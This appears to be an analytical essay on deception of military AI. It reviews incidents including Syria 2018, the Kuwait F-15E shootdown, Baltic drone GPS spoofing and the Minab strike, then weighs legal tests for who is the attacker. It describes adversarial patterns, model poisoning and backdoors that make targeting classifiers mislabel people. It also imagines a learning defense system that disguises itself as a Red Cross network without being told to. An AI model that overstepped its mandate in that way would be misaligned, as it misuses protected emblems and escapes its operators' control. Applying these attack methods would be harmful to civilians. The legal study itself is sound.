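The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts have since built on that principle in a proposal for military AI more generally.

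The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025. Its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers command, control and communications as well as the decision to fire, and demands human control and oversight of all of them until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. When the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on the draft earlier, 118 states were in favor, 9 were against and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations. The nine included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that no nuclear weapons state supported the resolution. Some of the opponents had already accepted human control over nuclear use, so their votes do not show that they plan to give it up. The resolution is not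 binding.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders would keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons for themselves even without a pledge, because voters in democracies would punish a leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war and authoritarian rulers dislike sharing power. The Soviet Union came closest to an exception. According to Geist and Lohn, it reportedly considered a system that would launch missiles automatically after a first strike if it lost contact with the leadership, but chose a version that left the launch to officers.

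This is a good argument against the fear that a machine will decide to launch, but it doesn't address deception. A president can keep full control of the decision and still retaliate against an attack that never happened. A rule about evidence would help in that case, such as the Soviet practice, described by Podvig, of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating. False sensor data alone can't draw a country that follows such a rule into a launch. But the country risks losing missiles in their silos, and Geist and Lohn think Russia has moved the other way, toward launching while an attack is still in flight.

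## Incidents in which enemy deception was shown or alleged

No country has launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, but Syria's air defenses fired conventional missiles because of one in 2018. A commander on their own side blamed enemy deception. People have since made similar claims, some better supported than others, about an aircraft shot down off Syria, three others shot down over Kuwait, and drones that strayed into the Baltic states. The bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, is a useful contrast because the known explanations don't involve an enemy.

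### Syria, April 2018: missiles fired at nothing

On 17 April 2018, Syrian state media reported that air defenses had shot down missiles aimed at Shayrat, an air base in Homs province. State television showed pictures of what it said was an interception. A channel run by the Lebanese group Hezbollah reported six missiles fired at Shayrat and three at Dumair, a base near Damascus. Hours later, the Syrian military withdrew the claim. According to DW's *Syrian media retracts claim of missile attack* (2018), a military source said that "a false alarm" about intruders had set off the sirens and led crews to fire several missiles.

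A commander in the regional alliance that backed the Syrian government then attributed the incident to "a joint electronic attack" on the Syrian radar system by Israel and the United States. The commander, who spoke anonymously to Reuters and is quoted in Middle East Eye's *False alarm set off Syrian air defences*, said Russian experts had dealt with the problem. This account is compatible with the military's statement, since an electronic attack could have caused the false alarm that the crews experienced.

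The only evidence for deception is the commander's anonymous remark. The commander did not explain what the attack did to the radars. False echoes injected into the radars could have given the crews something to shoot at, but ordinary jamming probably would not. The US Defense Department said it had no military activity in the area. An Israeli military spokesman declined to comment, which means little because Israel generally avoided confirming its operations in Syria.

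Nervous crews could also explain the incident. The United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian government sites three days earlier, and Israel had struck another air base on 9 April. Crews who expect an attack need less evidence to believe one is happening, so an ordinary radar fault might have been enough to convince them. The commander had some reason to prefer sabotage as an explanation because it excuses the crews, although he also had to admit that an enemy could control what Syrian radars showed.

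The reported interceptions are odd, since there was nothing to intercept. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a war monitor based in Britain, reported big explosions near Shayrat and two bases outside Damascus, which may have been Syria's own missiles going off. Crews that count such explosions as hits can fire at false targets and still believe the system worked. Neither news report mentions AI.

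### The Russian Il-20, September 2018

Five months later, on the evening of 17 September, four Israeli F-16s bombed the Latakia area. A Syrian S-200, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, destroyed an Il-20 surveillance plane off the coast and killed the 15 people on board. The plane belonged to Russia, Syria's most powerful ally. The Russian defense ministry's spokesman said that the Israeli pilots had used the Il-20 as cover and had not warned Moscow about the raid, according to Meduza's *Putin says loss of a Russian warplane to Syria’s air defense* (2018).

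If the ministry was right, the Israelis misled the defenders without sending any false signal. A large four-engined plane like the Il-20 returns a much stronger radar echo than a fighter does, so a missile that homes on reflected radar waves may turn toward the plane when the two are close together. The missile would have followed a real echo from the wrong aircraft, or its crew would have mistaken the Il-20 for the target. Without a false signal, the accusation is hard to prove. Radar recordings could show that the jets were near the Il-20, but the pilots might have been there by chance.

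The Russian ministry called Israel's conduct a hostile act and threatened to retaliate (The Moscow Times, 2018). Later that day, President Putin said the event looked like a chain of tragic accidents, because "an Israeli jet did not shoot down our plane" (as translated in DW's *Putin*, 2018). He rejected a comparison with 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian jet. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, phoned Putin to express regret but held Syria responsible (Demerly and Cenciotti, *EVERYTHING WE KNOW ABOUT THE RUSSIAN Il-20M SHOT DOWN*, 2018).

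The Russian ministry judged responsibility by who had created the danger, whereas Putin judged it by who had fired. Under Putin's test, someone who tricks another party into shooting can never be the attacker.

Putin may have changed tone simply to avoid a confrontation with Israel. New facts probably don't explain the change, since AFP's *Putin* (2018) reports that he had signed off on the ministry's statement. According to The Moscow Times, his remarks somewhat defused the situation. He still said Russia should look into the matter seriously and promised more protection for Russian personnel in Syria. AI is very unlikely to have played a part on the Syrian side, because the S-200 is a Soviet design from the 1960s.

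### Three American jets over Kuwait, March 2026

On the third morning of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, called the shootdown "an apparent friendly fire incident" and said that Kuwait had acknowledged it. The jets went down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

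The statement referred to Kuwaiti "air defenses", which many people took to mean missiles fired from the ground. The Wall Street Journal soon reported, citing three people familiar with the initial findings, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three F-15Es. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, TWZ said it could not confirm this but thought it fitted the damage to one of the jets. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that, in this account, the pilot launched three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

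In June, Iran claimed some of the credit for the shootdown of the F-15Es. Three men whom state television presented as air force pilots said they had flown two F-5 jets to bomb Camp Buehring, an American base in the Kuwaiti desert. They said they flew below 50 feet (15 metres) and kept radio silence. By their account, the raid confused the Kuwaitis so badly that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es. Binnie notes in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* that the men hid their faces and wore no insignia, and that the report about the F/A-18 was still uncorroborated.

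CENTCOM's statement partly supports this story, because it lists Iranian aircraft among the attackers, but the timing is less clear. The pilots dated their raid to the second day of the war, 1 March. CENTCOM put the shootdown at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time that day, which was 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait. The pilots may have been using the American date, or they may have flown up to a day before the F-15Es went down. They also had an obvious interest in telling viewers at home that two old fighters had caused the United States to lose three modern ones.

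Even if the whole story is true, it describes confusion more than deception. Flying low and silently hides an aircraft, but the pilots described nothing that would have made an F-15E look Iranian. The raid could still have contributed to the mistake, because a defender who knows enemy jets have got through may fire on evidence he would have questioned the day before.

Friendly fire also happens without enemy deception. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM preliminarily assessed as "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). Slayton also reports that the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024 while trying to intercept Houthi missiles. In both cases enemy missiles or drones had put the shooters on alert,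 but nobody is known to have deceived them.

CENTCOM promised in March to release more information about the Kuwait incident, but no findings on the cause appear to be public. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service listed the three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. The listing identifies which side fired but doesn't explain why. No published account attributes any role to AI.

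### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states, 2026

There is much stronger evidence from the Baltic region that an enemy redirected a weapon. In May 2026, Lithuania said that Russia was using false satellite-navigation signals to steer Ukrainian attack drones into NATO airspace. It counted 36 spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three at the start of 2025. It said the transmitters could reach 450 kilometres. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine had launched most of the drones that crossed into Baltic airspace in the preceding months.

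A false position can divert a drone even if nobody takes over its controls. If a drone is flying due north and its receiver accepts a position 50 kilometres east of the true one, the autopilot steers west until the reported position is back on the planned route. The drone is then 50 kilometres west of that route. The same error would push a drone flying north through Russia toward the Gulf of Finland in the direction of Latvia and Estonia.

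Three incidents in May showed the consequences:

- On 7 May, a drone hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded.
- On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. It was the first time an allied jet had downed a drone believed to be Ukrainian.
- On 20 May, a drone alert sent people in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, into shelters, closed the airport and emptied parliament.

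Of these incidents, the strike on the Latvian depot is the clearest unintended engagement attributed to deception. Ukraine was attacking refineries and ports in Russia and had no reason to bomb Latvia, which supports it. The F-16 pilot over Estonia, by contrast, hit the intended target.

Lithuania's range figure needs some care. Signals from a transmitter on the ground travel roughly in a straight line, so the curve of the Earth limits their reach. For antenna height h₁ and aircraft height h₂ in metres, the usual estimate of the maximum distance in kilometres is:

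> d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

A transmitter 50 metres up can reach an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 440 kilometres away, close to Lithuania's figure, but it can reach a drone at 300 metres from only about 100 kilometres away. Estonia is roughly 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad at its nearest point, so a drone there would have to fly more than 4 kilometres up to receive the signal directly. Other transmitters nearer the drones' route may therefore have been involved, or the drones may have gone off course earlier. The number of transmitters in Kaliningrad can't by itself explain every stray drone, though this doesn't refute the claim of Russian spoofing.

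It is also unclear whether Russia wants the drones to land in NATO countries. Livingstone reports that the interference spikes whenever Ukrainian drones fly toward Russian targets, as one would expect if Russia were defending its ports and refineries and didn't much care where the drones went. To "steer" drones into Latvia, Russia would have to choose false positions that would send them there. The flight logs of a recovered drone might help settle this by showing whether the false positions were jumbled or shifted steadily in a way that would lead the drone to Latvia.

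The interference continued through the autumn. On 4 November, *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026), by the Ukrainian defense outlet Militarnyi, reported large-scale disruption along NATO's borders. It agreed with Lithuania that Russian equipment in Kaliningrad was affecting the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones.

A further wave of GPS interference disrupted navigation around Stockholm, Helsinki and Tallinn from 21 to 23 November, coinciding with a drone attack on the *Sparta II*, a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland. InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026) reports that Sweden's transport agency saw no sign of a natural cause, such as a solar storm, but would not blame a foreign state without specific evidence. Johannes Riber, a Danish naval officer, mainly suspected Russia and thought it might be showing its strength to its neighbors.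 Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, adds that an analyst traced the signals over Stockholm to a ship that had switched off its tracker. Riber and the analyst could both be right if the ship was working for Russia. Interference forced a Finnair flight to break off its approach to Kuopio, in Finland, and land from another direction.

NATO governments have blamed Russia for the drones but have not called them an armed attack. NATO has condemned the strikes and sent up jets, but when Livingstone wrote, no member had invoked Article 5, the alliance's mutual-defense clause. When a *Russian* drone hit an apartment block in Romania on 29 May and wounded two people, Romania's foreign minister said the strike could justify emergency consultations under Article 4.

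The false signals changed only the drones' estimates of their own position and did not deceive a model that recognizes targets. Recognition software could make such an error worse, because a drone that looked for oil tanks in its last seconds of flight might correctly recognize tanks in the wrong country. Livingstone does not report that the drone in Latvia carried such software.

### The Minab school strike, February 2026

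AI had a much larger role in the American bombing of Iran. The worst known mistake of that campaign was the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children (Airwars 2026, last updated in October). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

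The school had once been part of a military compound. It was walled off from the neighboring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the school also got its own entrance and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. American targeting records apparently did not reflect these changes.

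Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Accounts differ on whether the software contributed to the mistaken strike on a school. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. People who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed humans working with old information. Software can compare satellite images taken years apart and find new walls, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

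The ignored warnings fit poorly with the idea that people trusted the software too much. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff disregarded them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, staff accepted a target from the system while ignoring its warning that the information was old. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors.

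Nobody appears to have alleged that Iran deceived the Americans about the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came closest when he said that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, but that is a claim about where Iran put its weapons. If it were true of Minab, it would be an argument for having hit the school knowingly. The visible evidence was also accurate, since anyone who looked at a recent satellite picture could have seen the wall, the entrance and the playground.

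People still disagree about whether the strike was an accident, partly because they use the word differently. A CNN report carried by KEYT calls the strike accidental and quotes an official who traced the failures back years. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in Lamerd, where another strike hit a sports complex and homes. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the possibility of an accidental hit during an attack on the base next door.

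These accounts may agree on the basic facts. The missiles seem to have hit the building the Americans aimed at, so the strike was not an accident in the sense of a missile going astray. If the people who chose the building thought it was part of the base, they were mistaken. Anzalone quotes the mission as alleging an "indiscriminate attack", which is different from alleging that the Americans knew they were bombing children. Investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November.

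### Whether there is a confirmed case

None of these five incidents is a confirmed case in which an opponent deceived AI recognition and so caused the deaths of people whom nobody on the deployer's side meant to hit. There is good evidence of deception in the case of the Baltic drones, but it affected navigation rather than recognition, and the reported damage in Latvia was to property. At Minab, people were killed and AI was involved, but no enemy deception is known. In the other three incidents, nobody has shown that AI was involved.

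Enemy deception can't be ruled out in other incidents, because a wrong label looks the same in a system's log whether or not an opponent caused it. To confirm an induced error, investigators would need the original sensor data and the exact version of the model that processed it, so they could remove the suspicious marking or signal and check whether the model still made the mistake. They would also need evidence that an opponent had put the marking or signal there on purpose. Outsiders rarely get any of this. Nine months after the events in Kuwait and Minab, they still lack even the official explanations.

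| Incident | Who fired | What the deception affected | Evidence of deception | Accident or attack | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, April 2018 | Syrian air defenses | Radar, allegedly | One anonymous commander's remark | Syrian military: false alarm. Commander: electronic attack | None |
| Il-20, September 2018 | Syrian air defenses | The missile's or crew's choice of target, allegedly | Russian defense ministry's accusation | Ministry: hostile act. Putin: chance. Netanyahu: Syria's fault | None |
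| Kuwait, March 2026 | Kuwaiti forces, reportedly one F/A-18 | Nothing specific; Iranian pilots claim to have caused confusion | The pilots' own account, partly supported by CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft | CENTCOM: friendly fire. Pilots: result of their raid | None |
| Baltic states, 2026 | Ukraine launched the drones; a Romanian F-16 shot one down | The drones' estimates of their own position | Lithuania's transmitter count; interference that rises when drones fly | Lithuania: Russian interference. NATO: condemnation, but no Article 5 | None in the navigation error |
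| Minab, February 2026 | United States | Nothing | None, and no known allegation | Official quoted by CNN: accident. UN mission: reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime | Maven helped select targets in the campaign; its part in the mistake is disputed |

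## Who is legally the attacker when deception causes the shot

When President Putin played down the loss of the Il-20, he judged responsibility by who had fired. The law of war starts from much the same rule. It permits ruses, which are deceptions that break none of its specific prohibitions, and most camouflage, decoys and false signals are ruses. If a bomb misses its target because the enemy misled the crew, and destroys a house instead, it remains an attack by the side that dropped it, according to Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*

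Armies have relied on this rule even when civilians were at risk. In the Second World War, false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighborhoods by mistake. On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. Corn (2026), formerly the top lawyer at US Cyber Command, cites the dummies in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* and calls the law on such operations ill-defined and extremely dependent on the facts.

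Most of the duties that protect civilians fall on the attacker, so it matters which side that is. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States and Israel have not joined, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". An attacker must check that the target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and, under the rule of proportionality, hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Kwik worries that if deception makes it unclear who the attacker is, each side will name the other and neither will carry out these duties.

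### Why adversarial patterns strain the rule

The rule seems fair when the deployer could have seen through the trick. Kwik writes that people would blame a tank crew that obeyed a fake radio order to shoot its own troops. But an adversarial pattern may give even a careful deployer no chance to detect the deception. The system can pass every test and legal review because no tester showed it the pattern. An operator who looked at a patterned handbag would recognize it as a handbag, but an autonomous weapon may fire before anyone looks.

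His strongest examples of invisible patterns are digital changes to image files. The printed patches that researchers have tested on cars are easy to see. But his point mostly holds, because operators can see a patch without knowing how the model will respond to it.

Kwik's argument also covers more than he needs it to. He limits it to countermeasures that exploit machine learning, but a good dummy launcher is hard to detect too, and nobody has traditionally treated placing one as an attack. If responsibility shifts because the deployer can't detect the deception, it is hard to see why a convincing dummy beside a block of flats should be exempt.

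### Three tests

A group of legal experts published the non-binding *Oslo Manual* in 2020. Its Rule 45 makes a person who seizes control of a weapon responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. The commentary is about hackers, but it also covers interference that falls short of full control, which is closer to what an adversarial pattern does. In Kwik's reading, responsibility shifts to the deceiver if he knowingly or intentionally directs the weapon at a target or type of target of his choice, or if he intends it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If indiscriminate fire is merely foreseeable, the deployer remains the attacker, though the deceiver may have broken more general duties of care.

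William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, calls it a "parry" when a defender turns violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one. In his view, the defender does not become the attacker, because the defender isn't trying to use the weapon as his own. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Boothby still finds it difficult to call mere deflection an attack, but he sees a strong argument that a defender who takes complete control of a missile and uses it against the enemy has become the attacker. He expects the many cases in between to be hard to classify.

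Kwik asks instead whether the deceiver could reasonably have foreseen the harm. He borrows this test from the law on cyber operations, which faced a similar problem because code isn't violent in itself. Lawyers widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if whoever launches it can reasonably expect it to cause death, injury or damage, according to *Scenario 27*, a legal case study from NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia (CCDCOE). They have said much less about how foreseeable the harm must be.

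Kwik sorts deceptions into five strategies by what the deceiver wants, and gives a verdict on each.

| Strategy | What the deceiver wants | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The system fires on the deployer's own forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The system fires on civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The system wastes its fire on anything except the deceiver's forces | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
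| False negative | The system misses the deceiver's forces | No, though some might say yes if it seriously harms the deployer's military capacity |
| Random drop | The system makes more errors of any kind | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |

He departs from the *Oslo Manual* on the third strategy. In his view, a deceiver who foresees that the system will fire indiscriminately becomes an attacker, even without wanting that result. His reason is that the deployer cannot detect many such deceptions beforehand.

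Timing affects what a deceiver can foresee. Suppose someone poisons a model so that it reports targets more readily, but the deployer will not use it until next month, at a time and place the deployer chooses. Kwik thinks the harm is then too abstract for the poisoning to be an attack. With a backdoor, which is poisoning with a trigger, the deceiver instead decides when and where to show the trigger. Kwik considers backdoors the most likely of these methods to qualify as attacks.

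### Handbags near a market

Kwik briefly raises the case of a force that makes an autonomous system classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, to draw fire away from its own soldiers. The three tests give the same answer in some versions of this case but not in others, depending on what the deceiver knew and wanted. The table shows which side would be responsible for the attack under each test.

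| What the deceiver knew and wanted | *Oslo Manual* | Boothby | Kwik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted shoppers shot, to discredit the deployer | Deceiver | Deceiver | Deceiver |
| Wanted only to protect its soldiers, but knew the system would shoot people carrying handbags | Probably deceiver | Unclear | Deceiver |
| Wanted only to protect its soldiers, and foresaw wrong shots near the market without knowing at what | Deployer | Deployer | Deceiver |
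| Did not know about the market and had no reason to expect one | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

In the second version, the deceiver has in effect picked a type of target, people with handbags. That probably satisfies the *Oslo Manual*, under which either knowledge or intention is enough. The answer under Boothby's test is unclear, because the deceiver goes beyond a parry by deciding what type of target the weapon will hit, but only wants to turn the fire away, as in a parry.

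The split is clearest in the third version, where the interference makes the system mistake bags, umbrellas and tools for rifles, more or less unpredictably. Under the *Oslo Manual*, the deployer remains the attacker unless the deceiver *intended* the indiscriminate fire. Two deceivers could therefore use the same pattern, expect the same deaths and get different verdicts because only one of them intended the indiscriminate fire. Boothby concedes that this intent is likely to be difficult to establish. An investigator can more easily establish whether a deceiver should have expected shoppers, for example by finding out whether a market opened every Friday.

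Kwik's test protects the shoppers best in that version, because only the deceiver knows that the handbags are dangerous. Applied consistently, however, the test would classify some traditional ruses as attacks, as the dummy launcher example shows.

The *Oslo Manual* says that if a weapon crashes and harms civilians while two enemies are contesting control of it, it may be impossible to attribute responsibility to either. This would apply to a hacker fighting an operator for control of a sentry gun, but not to a pattern on a handbag, which involves no struggle for control. CCDCOE is more willing to assign responsibility. It says a defender bears at least some responsibility if it interferes with an incoming missile when it could predict that doing so would put its own civilians at greater risk.

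All three tests also omit the condition in the treaty's definition that the violence must be "against the adversary". In one of CCDCOE's hypothetical incidents, a state hacks an incoming missile and steers it into a neighborhood on its own territory to accuse the enemy of a war crime. The study concludes that this is not an "attack", because the state directed the missile at people under its own control. It clearly violates those people's right to life under human rights law.

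If that is correct, the location of the market matters as much as the deceiver's intentions. A deployer's weapons often fire into territory that the deceiver holds, and a deceiver who wanted the shoppers there dead would still not be an attacker in the treaty's sense. The verdicts against the deceiver fit a market that the deployer controls, such as one in an occupied town. Kwik describes an occupied town in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), where one side gives townspeople turtle figurines that the occupier's sentry guns classify as rifles. He concludes that handing out the turtles was itself an attack on civilians.

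### What each side still owes civilians

A deceiver that is not the attacker must still take constant care to spare civilians, distinguish them from fighters, and protect those under its control from the dangers of its operations. Kwik infers that it may not use a pattern that will obviously send the system on a rampage in a crowded street. But it has no duty of proportionality, so in the third version of the handbag case, the *Oslo Manual* and Boothby would let the deceiver go ahead without weighing the expected deaths against the military benefit. Kwik would require the deceiver to weigh them.

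If the deceiver is the attacker, the deployer must still monitor its systems, intervene when they endanger civilians, and make them resilient to deception, as Directive 3000.09 also requires of American weapons with AI. These duties cover only deceptions that the deployer could foresee and identify. The deceiver's violations don't release the deployer from these duties. Kwik compares this with human shields, where a force that sees its enemy hiding behind civilians may not launch a disproportionate strike and blame the enemy for the deaths.

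Corn doubts that corrupting an enemy's decisions should count as controlling its weapons, partly because treating it that way could relieve the firing side of its duty to take precautions. That risk exists if only one side can be the attacker, and Kwik does write of responsibility "transferring" to the deceiver. But the law could treat both sides as attackers. CCDCOE treats a missile launch as one attack and the enemy's redirection of the missile as another. If courts took the same approach to the market case, the deployer and the deceiver would each owe the shoppers an attacker's full duties. This seems the better solution, although it doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

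When the deceived AI is a decision-support system, a person still decides whether to fire. In the Lieber Institute essay, Kwik asks whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the corrupted advice, and whether the deceiver could foresee that they would. The experiments on automation bias suggest that both answers depend on what the operator could see. A deceiver who knows that reviewers get only a label and a map symbol has good reason to expect them to accept a false label or symbol.

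### Making a machine see a civilian

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading him to trust that the law obliges him to protect someone, while intending to betray that trust. Posing as a civilian and then opening fire is a standard example. The handbag case is not perfidy, however many people die, because the deception makes protected people look like fighters instead of the reverse.

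Suppose that soldiers wear a pattern that makes a weapon's classifier output "civilian", walk up to the weapon's crew and kill them. The pattern alone would not have fooled a human soldier in the crew, and the software has no beliefs. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that a machine can't be deceived in law, because it only executes its programming. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if the pattern also led a human operator to cancel a strike.

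He has since helped to argue the opposite. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian codes. An enemy system classifies it as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then releases armed drones that kill the defenders. They consider this perfidy under existing law. Their test is whether a false signal of protection made the enemy's system hold back as the law requires, and whether the deceiver exploited that restraint to harm people.

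Their main argument is that the more faithfully an army programs its weapons to spare civilians and medics, the easier those weapons are to exploit. If the law allowed this exploitation, armies would have a reason to make their systems ignore signs of protection, which would put real ambulances at greater risk. The main objection is that Article 37 uses the words "confidence" and "believe", which describe states of mind. The lawyers acknowledge this but think the rule's purpose should decide the question. Their definition covers only deceptions that people designed deliberately.

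Proof could be difficult even if a court agreed with them. The soldiers may know only that the weapon ignores them when they wear the pattern. As Kwik points out in the Lieber Institute essay, they can't see whether the classifier has labelled them "civilian", "Red Cross" or nothing at all. A deceiver who never knew the label was a protected one could deny intending to abuse it.

A soldier who wears the pattern only to escape is in a different position, because Article 37 prohibits such deception only if it causes death, injury or capture. States outside the treaty, such as the United States and Israel, dispute how far that condition reaches. Based on the condition, Kwik and Wiese write in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) that posing as a civilian purely for defense seems permissible.

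Special emblems such as the red cross have stronger protection. Kwik and Wiese consider the ban on misusing them absolute, so it applies whether the misuse deceives a person, a machine or nobody, and whether or not anyone intended it. They describe software that defends a military network and learns by trial and error. If it found that enemies rarely attack the Red Cross, it might disguise the network as a Red Cross system without being told to. Not knowing about the disguise would apparently not excuse the operators. It is less clear which digital signs count as emblems, since the rules were written for physical objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross has developed an authenticated digital emblem, which software would be very unlikely to forge.

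A deceiver could also make a surveillance system report dozens of civilians who aren't there, so that a strike on an arms depot looks disproportionate. This resembles the use of human shields, but Kwik's first instinct is that it doesn't legally count as that, because no real civilian is put in danger. He accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

### When the deployer makes an honest mistake

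A commander who approves a strike on a bus because the screen shows a launcher has made a mistake of fact. The commander's personal guilt and the deployer's precautions are separate legal questions.

The commander's liability depends mainly on what they believed. The war crime of deliberately attacking civilians requires intent, and someone who honestly thought the bus was a launcher did not intend to attack civilians. Recklessness is harder to classify. NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026) describes Mun-eon Park's argument that people may still be liable if they foresee possible unlawful harm and proceed regardless. That reasoning could apply both to a commander who had seen the system mislabel buses before and to a deceiver who expected the market to be full.

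The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so sincerely believing that it is military is not enough. CCDCOE considers a state that aims a missile at a civilian neighborhood because of flawed intelligence, although it had the means to identify the target precisely. The state may have broken the law despite its sincere belief, but a simple error of judgment would not be enough for a violation.

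An induced error can therefore help or hurt the deployer's defense. If no feasible check would have exposed a good dummy or an unknown pattern, the deployer has probably met its duty. If a drone was overhead and nobody asked for an image of the bus, the deception doesn't excuse the missing check. The deployer also has to preserve the evidence. Kwik notes that the deployer is probably the only party able to work out what went wrong with its system, and that a deceiver can quickly remove a pattern once it has worked.

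The deceiver's intervention may complicate the question of cause. In CCDCOE's incident, the defending state hacked the badly aimed missile and steered it elsewhere in the same neighborhood, so the harm came from the hack. On one reading of the law, careless targeting that causes no harm does not violate the duty to take precautions. A deceived deployer might try a similar argument, but it would be weaker because the careless check and the deception would cause the harm together. The bus would have survived if the operator had looked properly.

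### Harm to a third state

The law attributes the conduct of armed forces to their state, so whose conduct is at issue is usually clear. It attributes the shot to the deployer's state, even if software selected the target, and the pattern or false signal to the deceiver's state. Both states can be responsible for the same deaths if each broke a rule that bound it. Between the two warring states, the main rules are those on attacks, precautions and perfidy.

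If the weapon hits a country outside the war, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter applies, which forbids states to use force against one another. In the Lieber Institute essay, Boothby imagines that State B fires a missile at State A, which deflects it onto State C. He asks, but does not answer, whether A, B or both have violated Article 2(4), and whether it matters if either knew where the missile would land.

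The answer depends largely on whether a state can violate Article 2(4) by accident. Van Benthem and Schmitt (2026) concluded in *Drones over Europe*, published on the law and policy website Just Security, that the law on this is unclear. They want states to clarify it, partly because of AI.

If the prohibition on using force requires an intention to strike the third state, the firing state has not violated it, because it was aiming at its enemy. A deceiver who deliberately steered the missile into the third state probably has, but one who only wanted to push it off course has not. People in the third state could therefore be killed without either side having unlawfully used force against that state. If the prohibition requires no intention, the firing state may have violated it even though the enemy's deception redirected its weapon. The deceiver may have violated it too, if sending a false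 signal that redirects someone else's missile counts as using force. Under an intermediate rule, knowledge of the risk could matter. A state that kept firing along a border after several weapons had strayed across it would have a weaker claim to have been surprised.

The Baltic drone diversions offer a little evidence of how states react. After Ukrainian drones entered Latvia in May 2026, Latvia summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires to protest, Just Security reports. Three days later, Ukraine's foreign ministry said investigations had proved that Russia diverted the drones deliberately. Latvia complained to the alleged deceiver instead of holding only Ukraine responsible for the drones it had launched. But the protest doesn't establish that Latvia thought Russia had used force against it, and Latvia had a political reason to complain to Moscow because it supports Ukraine.

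Even a violation of Article 2(4) would not automatically permit the third state to respond with force. The Charter allows self-defense against an "armed attack", which CCDCOE warns against confusing with an "attack" under the law of war. The deceiver could therefore count as an attacker under the rules that protect civilians without giving anyone a right to go to war.

### A manual in preparation

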